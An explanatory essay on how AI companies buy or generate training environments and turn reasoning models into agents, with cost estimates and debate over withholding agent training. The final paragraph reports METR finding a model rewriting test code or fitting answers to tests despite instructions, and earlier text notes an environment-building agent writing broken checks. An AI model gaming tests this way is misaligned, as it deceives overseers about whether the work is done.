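Patel argues that companies would not pay for an ability they already had. If training on mathematics alone made a model a good agent, they could keep buying mathematics problems, which are easy to produce. Instead they pay for copies of office software, and sellers' revenues suggest they are paying more each year.

In August 2026, Halluminate tested seven leading models on the checks that an investor makes before buying a company. The best model averaged 51% across 88 tasks. In one task, an agent had to revise a contract using 160 files, 21 emails and four sets of meeting notes while the terms of the deal changed. Agents left out required changes or relied on information that later messages had replaced. These look like failures to keep track of a long task. But agents also chose the wrong method of analysis, which is a failure of reasoning. Halluminate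 sells its customers environments aimed at the weaknesses its own benchmark finds.

A purchase of training data shows that the buyer expected an improvement worth the price, but not how much of the ability the model already had. OpenAI bought mathematics problems from Vouteau's earlier company. If paying to train a skill showed that the skill was separate from everything a model learns in pretraining, that purchase would show the same about mathematical reasoning.

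The improvement might also be general. One researcher told Barber and Denain that tasks should draw on shared skills, which fits Amodei's view that companies buy a wide range of tasks to make models generalize. If that works, a copy of Salesforce is useful for much more than teaching a model to use Salesforce. Shao notes that a company whose models carry skills over to related work may need to buy fewer examples. Rising revenues suggest that this has not yet reduced total demand, but companies may be moving on to new kinds of work.

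AI companies also have reason to pay for training that makes agents more reliable. If an agent files 90% of expense claims correctly, someone still has to check all of them, because nobody knows which 10% are wrong. At 99.9%, the company using the agent might check only a sample, so the improvement from 90% to 99.9% could be worth more to it than the first 90%.

Some of this spending may improve benchmark scores and little else. Prime Intellect, which runs an open exchange for training environments, has offered rewards for building environments based on prominent benchmarks. Training on tasks that closely resemble a benchmark can raise a model's score more than it improves the model's ordinary work. An AI company competing for customers might still pay for the higher score.

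Coding environments are in the greatest demand, and they are the hardest to classify as training either general reasoning or capabilities beyond it. Kourabi and Patel report that the OpenAI model that won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad was a version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model, and that it benefited from large amounts of mathematics and code data. They also report that OpenAI pools data from its different projects for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning, and that this improves its models generally. OpenAI's spending on programming agents may therefore also make its models better at mathematics.

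The shift from mathematics to office work is somewhat better evidence than the total, because it shows which tasks companies chose when both kinds were for sale. They probably would not have moved so far towards office software if abstract problems had produced the same improvement for less. But one founder attributed the shift to AI companies looking for work that is valuable and easy to measure. Models can also solve more of the available mathematics problems than before, so fewer are useful for training.

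Most of the people who describe this market profit from it. Mechanize, Halluminate, OOAK and the founders Barber and Denain interviewed all sell environments, and each benefits if customers think that skills don't transfer. The AI companies' purchases are better evidence than the sellers' explanations, but they support only the conclusion that reasoning did not make models good enough at office work for their developers to stop buying environments.

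### Models that build their own environments

Some developers now have models do much of the work of building training environments. DeepSeek used an agent to make more than 1,800 environments for DeepSeek-V3.2, and several larger projects followed in 2026.

The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team produced about 800,000 software tasks for a small programming model. The team used models and simple rules to put faults into working programs, and kept a fault only if it made an existing test fail and undoing it made the test pass again. The team also had an agent build environments from real repairs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. That agent sometimes took shortcuts and wrote checks that didn't work, so the team trained a separate model to do the job better.

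At Mechanize's figure of $2,400 per task, training on 800,000 tasks would cost about $1.9 billion. Qwen surely spent far less, because its model uses only 3 billion parameters at a time and some of the tasks supplied examples for mid-training, which does not require 64 attempts at each task.

DeepSeek describes a more elaborate process in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). To turn a public software project into a task, it uses several agents:

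1. The first agent checks that the project can run in isolation and that a program can test changes to it. It then chooses a starting point and designs the work and the tests.
2. A second agent installs the software, writes the instructions and removes anything that would give away the solution.
3. Several other agents attempt the task.
4. An inspector reads their attempts and looks for errors, loopholes and tests that don't match the instructions.
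5. If the task fails inspection, a repair agent corrects it, adjusts tests that are too easy or too hard, and sends it back for checking.

DeepSeek also trained its model to write better tasks, rewarding difficulty and correctness, but called the ability "far from perfect". Employees and outside partners also use the model in their daily work and report its failures, which DeepSeek turns into new environments. The company credits better data and environments with essentially all the gains from this stage of training, because it left the algorithms unchanged. DeepSeek isn't known for selling environments, which makes its testimony about their value more useful. But the gains may not be specific to agency, since the training covered reasoning too.

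The clearest figures on cost come from Agent World Model, a project by researchers at the software company Snowflake and the University of North Carolina. *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team started with the names of 100 popular websites and had GPT-5 generate 1,000 environments with ten tasks each. For each environment, GPT-5 wrote the tasks first, then the database they needed, the tools for using it, and code to check the result. If code failed to run, GPT-5 received the error message and tried again, up to five times.

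The reported cost was $57.09 per 100 samples. If a sample is one environment with its tasks, that is about 57 cents per environment and six cents per task. The cheapest task in Barber and Denain's range costs thousands of times as much.

These are not the same product, however. Agents needed a median of six steps for the generated tasks, and the environments contained many faults. Wang, Xu and colleagues had three models generate 100 environments each and counted the results:

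| Generator | Environment code that ran | Environments with bugs | Bugs per environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 89% | 2.1 |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 83% | 2.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 77% | 100% | 3.8 |

Most of the bugs affected only a few tools or unusual inputs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged that bugs blocked 11.5% of the tasks in GPT-5's environments, and GPT-5.1 judged that they blocked 14%.

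Even with these faults, the environments were useful for training. After training on about half of them, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved from 54% to 66% on a test of tool calling and from 26% to 33% on the customer-service test τ²-bench. Its tool-calling score rose 27 points on the problems that needed the fewest calls but only one point on those that needed the most. Wang, Xu and colleagues think performance on hard tasks depends more on the model's underlying ability. That may explain why companies still pay people to write difficult tasks.

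The number of environments also mattered. Training a smaller model on ten of them made it worse, while 100 brought large gains and 526 brought more. A company that builds its own environments can add variety cheaply, but it has to make sure the environments really differ. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) finds that researchers have established ways to check whether a generated environment is correct, but have done much less work on measuring its diversity, complexity and resemblance to the real world.

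### Is better reasoning making agent training cheaper?

Better models have almost certainly lowered the price of a simple task. The Agent World Model comparison suggests that stronger generators waste less work, since Claude Sonnet 4.5's code ran 99% of the time and the weaker Qwen model's code ran 77% of the time. But skill at software may matter more than general reasoning. GPT-5 was at least as strong as Claude Sonnet 4.5 at mathematics, yet its code failed more often. Building an environment means writing software, and Claude models have tended to be better at that than their general scores would predict.

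The models that build environments were themselves trained as agents. Qwen trained one specifically for the job, and DeepSeek's agents install software, run tests and repair one another's work. So an AI company that saves money by generating tasks is partly benefiting from its earlier spending on agent training. Nobody has shown that a model trained only to reason could build environments as cheaply.

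Lower task prices can reduce only part of the total bill, because the company must also pay for computing power. In the example of 10,000 tasks, the company pays $26 million to $44 million in total, including $24 million for computing power, so free tasks would save it between 8% and 45%. That percentage would be higher if computing power cost less than Mechanize forecast, but the saving could disappear if the free tasks were bad enough to waste the training. DeepSeek's automated process is also expensive to run, since training V4.1-Flash created demand for millions of simulated computers running at the same time.

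As models improve, they also need harder tasks. Halluminate's chief executive, Jerry Wu, estimates that its environments have to double in complexity every six to eight months to remain useful to the leading models. At that pace, they would become 8 to 16 times as complex in two years. Wu's company benefits if customers believe they must keep buying new environments, but reinforcement learning does need tasks that a model sometimes fails. So even if better reasoning makes each task cheaper to produce, companies may keep spending as much or more on tasks their newest models still fail.

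## How cheaply can a strong reasoner be turned into an agent?

Even if acting autonomously is a distinct ability, it may cost very little to add to a model that already reasons well. If so, anyone who pays for better reasoning also pays for most of what an agent needs. Funding reasoning separately from agency makes a lasting difference only if the model needs agent training, that training stays expensive as reasoning improves, and nobody else will pay for it.

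Suppose a foundation spends $100 million on a strong reasoning model and publishes the weights, but refuses to fund agent training. If that training costs $1 million, many companies could add it within months, so the refusal would cause only a short delay. If it costs $100 million, few could afford it, and the delay might last years. Keeping the weights private would also prevent outsiders from retraining the model, whatever the price.

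### Changing only the scaffold

The easiest way to turn a strong reasoner into an agent is to modify its scaffold and leave the model's weights unchanged. Kwa and colleagues report that METR modified its scaffolds for o1-preview and o1 because the two models seemed to struggle with using tools, responding to feedback and generally acting as agents.

Adapting a scaffold can take very little work. In June 2025 METR spent about one workday on each of several DeepSeek and Qwen models, using versions of Triframe, the scaffold that proposes and rates several commands before running one. These are its results for DeepSeek's models, with two older models for comparison:

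| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 18 minutes | 3.9 minutes |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | March 2025 | 23 minutes | 5.3 minutes |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 27 minutes | 4.3 minutes |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | May 2025 | 31 minutes | 3.8 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | October 2024 | 29 minutes | 4.6 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 39 minutes | 6.0 minutes |

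R1's lead over V3 is larger here than the two minutes METR found on its earlier tasks, which somewhat weakens the case against reasoning training. But the confidence intervals overlap widely (9 to 35 minutes for V3, 14 to 51 for R1), and at an 80% success rate the lead almost disappears. A day of scaffold work turned R1 into an agent that could finish some half-hour tasks but was dependable only on tasks of about four minutes.

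Scaffolds seem to matter less once a model has had agent training. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, however, argues that much of the recent improvement in real-world agents came from Claude Code and Codex, the scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI sell, and that METR missed this improvement because it tested models in its own scaffolds. If that were right, much of an agent's ability could be added to a model with software.

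METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared two models' performance in different agent scaffolds. Claude Opus 4.5 did about equally well in Claude Code and in a simple loop, with Claude Code ahead in 50.7% of random resamplings of the results. GPT-5 did better in Codex than in Triframe in only 14.5% of resamplings. Quadrupling the token budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code barely changed its time horizon.

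People who use Claude Code and Codex mostly check in on the work, while METR's agents worked alone. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering more help, although there was no user. The commercial scaffolds may therefore be more useful in ordinary work than in METR's tests. On unattended tasks, though, a better scaffold helped these two models only a little, while V3 had depended heavily on one.

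### From fixed steps to free action

A more thorough conversion trains the model on records of another agent's work. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi-Dev*, did this with a model that had mostly learned to repair software in fixed steps. They built it as follows:

1. They took Qwen2.5-72B-Base, a pretrained model, and continued its training on about 150 billion tokens of software data.
2. They fine-tuned it on repairs by DeepSeek-R1, including R1's long chains of thought.
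3. They used reinforcement learning to improve its repairs. The model received the relevant files and wrote a change in one reply, and the reward was 1 if the tests passed.
4. They fine-tuned it on 5,016 public transcripts of Claude 3.7 Sonnet working as a software agent. They did no reinforcement learning on agent tasks.

Before the last step, the model scored 48.0% on SWE-bench Verified in a fixed workflow, writing one repair and one test per problem. After it, the model did no worse as an agent that chose its own actions, scoring 48.6% in a single attempt. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about the same.

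Yang and colleagues also trained copies of the model from earlier stages on the transcripts. The raw pretrained copy needed all 5,016 to reach its best single-attempt score. The copy that had been through the first three steps matched that score after about 100, so the earlier training had cut the agent data needed about fiftyfold.

Most of that saving may have come from software knowledge, because a copy given only the first training step caught up with the others after training on 200 transcripts. The long chains of thought and reinforcement learning helped most when agent data was extremely scarce.

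In the first step, Yang and colleagues also included about 10 billion tokens of simulated sessions in which a model searched a repository, opened files and edited them, but could not run any code. They gave this data four times its normal weight, so it made up about 40 billion of the 150 billion training tokens. The 5,016 transcripts contained only about 0.4 billion. Kimi-Dev is therefore good evidence that a model already trained on software tasks can become an agent with little further training, but weaker evidence that a pure reasoner can.

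A further comparison shows where the earlier training helped. After fine-tuning on all the transcripts, each copy made three attempts at the 500 problems:

| Starting model | Correct when first repair was finished | Net gain by the end | Total correct out of 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pretrained model | 484 | 94 | 578 |
| After all three earlier steps | 605 | 113 | 718 |

Most of the better-trained copy's advantage came from writing a correct repair before running the tests. But it also turned about 13% of its initial failures into successes, compared with 9% for the raw copy. It kept solving more problems when allowed more than 70 turns, while the raw copy levelled off at around 50. Yang and colleagues suggest that the habit of checking work in a long chain of thought carried over to longer sessions.

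### A hundred thousand transcripts

In *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) started with a model that was closer to a finished reasoner. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, which can write a long chain of thought, on 100,000 agent transcripts. The tasks came from software faults, questions about using computers, and questions about a cryptocurrency platform. The data and models from the project, called OpenThoughts-Agent, are public.

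| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 29.1% | 54.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 7.5% | 26.2% |
| Aider Polyglot (code editing) | 28.9% | 32.4% |
| BFCL (tool calling) | 68.3% | 85.9% |
| MedAgentBench (healthcare) | 6.8% | 47.8% |
| GAIA (research questions) | 9.7% | 23.6% |
| FinanceAgent-Terminal (finance) | 9.3% | 44.0% |
| Average | 22.8% | 44.8% |

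The healthcare and finance scores rose by 41 and 35 points, although the training transcripts came from other subjects. Code editing, which the training data covered much more closely, improved by less than four points. The model probably already had much of the knowledge it needed for the healthcare and finance tasks but lacked practice at using tools to apply it. These results support both sides of the dispute, because the model needed agent training to do well, but some of what it learned carried over to other subjects.

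The smaller Qwen3-8B improved by 17 points, from 10.2% to 27.4%, with the same amount of data. The larger model gained 22 points, so the better starting model benefited somewhat more from the training. Raoof and colleagues tested only Qwen3 models, so they could not separate the effect of reasoning from that of size or pretraining.

They also tried reinforcement learning on Qwen3-8B, with three tests of software and command-line work:

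| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 2.7% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 3.6% |
| Fine-tuning on transcripts | 15.1% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 21.7% |

Reinforcement learning barely improved the original model, which had too few successes to learn from. After the model learned the basics from transcripts, reinforcement learning raised its score by more than six points.

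Short programming-contest problems worked best for this reinforcement learning, producing better results than tasks built from real repositories. Each problem needed a single function, with no repository to explore and no work across several files, although the model still solved it by issuing commands in a scaffold. This fits the idea that practice at reasoning helps more once a model can act, though Raoof and colleagues tested it only at this small size.

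### What 239 transcripts added

*daVinci-Agency* (2026) describes an attempt to use far less data. The researchers linked up to five successive changes to the same software project into one long task. They kept 239 transcripts, averaging 85,000 tokens and 116 tool calls, and used them to fine-tune several models. The scores are averages over six tests of programming and tool use:

| Starting model | Before | After | Gain (points) |
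|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 28.0% | 29.2% | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 29.5% | 30.7% | 1.2 |
| GLM-4.6 | 44.1% | 47.5% | 3.4 |

GLM-4.6, the strongest of these models, gained the most. Its score on the tool-use test Toolathlon rose from 15.7% to 23.1%. But that test and a scientific programming test accounted for more than four fifths of the average gain, and its score on airline customer service fell slightly.

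GLM-4.6 had also written the transcripts, so it was learning from its own successful work, while the Qwen models had to imitate another model. That may explain part of the difference. GLM-4.6 was already a capable agent, so its result shows that a small amount of well-chosen data can improve an agent, but not that 239 transcripts can turn a model into one. Qwen3-32B gained about one point from them, compared with 22 points from the 100,000 transcripts of OpenThoughts-Agent on a different set of tests.

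Fine-tuning on more transcripts can make an agent worse. When the researchers fine-tuned GLM-4.6 on 66,000 transcripts from SWE-Smith, the project that also supplied Kimi-Dev's 5,016, its SWE-bench Verified score fell from 60.8% to 40.4%. Imitating Claude 3.7 Sonnet had raised Kimi-Dev's score to 48.6%, but GLM-4.6 was already above that level before fine-tuning. Training on another model's transcripts may therefore be an easy way to catch up with older agents, but it is unlikely to help a model surpass newer ones.

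### The cost compared with pretraining

Training cost depends mainly on the size of the model and the number of tokens it processes. For a given model, the share of tokens therefore gives a rough idea of the share of computing power. The 14.8 trillion tokens of DeepSeek-V3-Base's pretraining serve here as a typical amount for a large model:

| Agent data | Approximate tokens processed | Share of 14.8 trillion |
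|---|---|---|
| daVinci-Agency, one pass | 20 million | 0.0001% |
| Kimi-Dev's 5,016 transcripts | 0.4 billion | 0.003% |
| OpenThoughts-Agent, upper estimate | 23 billion | 0.15% |
| Kimi-Dev's simulated sessions | 40 billion | 0.3% |

The OpenThoughts-Agent figure assumes that the final training, like the project's smaller experiments, limited each transcript to 32,768 tokens and made seven passes through the data. Even the largest of these amounts is well under 1% of pretraining.

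The computing cost is also low. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on 10,000 transcripts took 160 hours of processor time, and the best reinforcement learning run took about 1,100 hours. At an assumed $3 an hour, those runs cost roughly $500 and $3,300.

These figures leave out the cost of finding a recipe that works. Raoof and colleagues ran more than 100 experiments, which at 160 hours each would have taken at least 16,000 hours and cost about $48,000. Other teams can use the results without paying for those experiments again. Raoof and colleagues found, for example, that the choice of tasks could change the Terminal-Bench score from 0.4% to 10.9%, and that GPT-5.3-Codex was a worse teacher than the weaker GLM-4.7.

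A much larger omission is the cost of making the teacher models good agents, which other companies had already paid. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote Kimi-Dev's transcripts, and GLM-4.7 wrote those for OpenThoughts-Agent. Without these teachers, a developer would have had to start with human demonstrations or with reinforcement learning from rare successes. The low price is therefore available only to developers who can copy an existing agent. For a funder, this means that withholding agent training from an open model will only briefly keep it from becoming an agent, because others have already covered most of the cost.

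### What larger training programs add

Frontier developers spend far more than this on agent training, which would be hard to explain if cheap fine-tuning gave the same results.

Agents trained with the cheap recipes still score well below some proprietary models. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenThoughts-Agent scored 54.0% and Kimi-Dev scored 48.6% as an agent. Yang and colleagues list 72.7% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 74.9% for GPT-5, both from 2025. They also list 60.7% for gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model less than a third the size of Kimi-Dev, so model size alone does not explain the gap.

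Two DeepSeek models suggest what a developer's full program can add. R1-0528, an update to DeepSeek's reasoning model, scored 57.6% in a fixed workflow that generated 40 possible repairs and 40 tests for each problem. Three months later, DeepSeek released V3.1, which has the same number of parameters and scored 66.0% in a single attempt as an agent. The eight-point gap does not measure the effect of agent training. R1-0528 would probably have scored lower in one attempt on its own, because a fixed workflow does some of the agent's work and choosing among 40 repairs is a considerable advantage. DeepSeek may also have improved V3.1 in other ways.

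The gap is wider on less familiar work. OpenThoughts-Agent completed only 26.2% of Terminal-Bench 2.0 after training on 100,000 transcripts. Roughly tripling the data, from 31,600 to 100,000, added five points. If each further tripling added the same, reaching 50% would take about 24 million transcripts. A stronger starting model or reinforcement learning would probably get there sooner, but collecting more transcripts for the same model soon becomes expensive.

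None of these projects tested its agents on work lasting days, such as the longest MirrorCode tasks, or on operating a computer through its screen. Most of the tests involve software or a command line, where feedback is quick and public transcripts are plentiful. An agent for insurance claims would need transcripts of that work, which companies have less reason to publish. So the extra training may be cheap for short software tasks but expensive for much of the work customers want agents to do.

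Even so, a given level of autonomy is probably getting cheaper. Kimi-Dev used a public dataset to match a leading agent from October 2024, and OpenThoughts-Agent passed it with a model less than half the size. But the best agents have also improved, and a developer that wants to match them must still pay for much more than transcripts.

### Arguments about withholding agent training

Some researchers want AI to become better at answering questions without becoming better at acting. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and estimate probabilities but pursue no goals of its own. Scientists could still use it for research, and it could check the plans of other AI systems for danger. Most of the harms that concern Bengio and colleagues require a system that acts, so they would rather not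 build one until researchers know how to control it.

Their proposal goes further than withholding agent training from a model like R1. They also distrust the kind of training that produces reasoning models, which rewards a model for achieving results, because it may give the model goals that nobody intended.

The essayist Gwern Branwen gave the best-known reply years earlier, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). Branwen argued that customers will prefer a system that does the work to one that only advises, so developers who refuse to build agents will lose to those who do. Branwen also thought that acting makes a system more intelligent, because it can choose which information to collect and which calculations to run. On that view, developers who didn't build agents would eventually fall behind in reasoning too.

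Practice at household tasks and web searches hardly improved small models' mathematics, so these results give Branwen's second argument little support so far. The commercial argument is stronger, because companies already pay a lot for agent training.

Open release makes it even harder to keep a model from becoming an agent by withholding agent training. Raoof and colleagues published their data and models to help researchers outside the large companies. They acknowledge that others could use such agents to act without authorization on shared systems, and they recommend isolation and human supervision. Anyone can now apply their recipe to a newer open model whose developer left out agent training.

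A developer that keeps its weights private has more control, but customers can still put its model in a scaffold. The resulting agent may have had little training in how to behave as one. In June 2025 tests, METR found 15 attempts to cheat in 1,048 runs of R1-0528, compared with 2 for the original R1. The agents usually wrote answers to fit the test cases or changed the testing code despite instructions not to. Withholding agent training would probably have made R1-0528 less capable in a scaffold, but it would not have made the model more honest.
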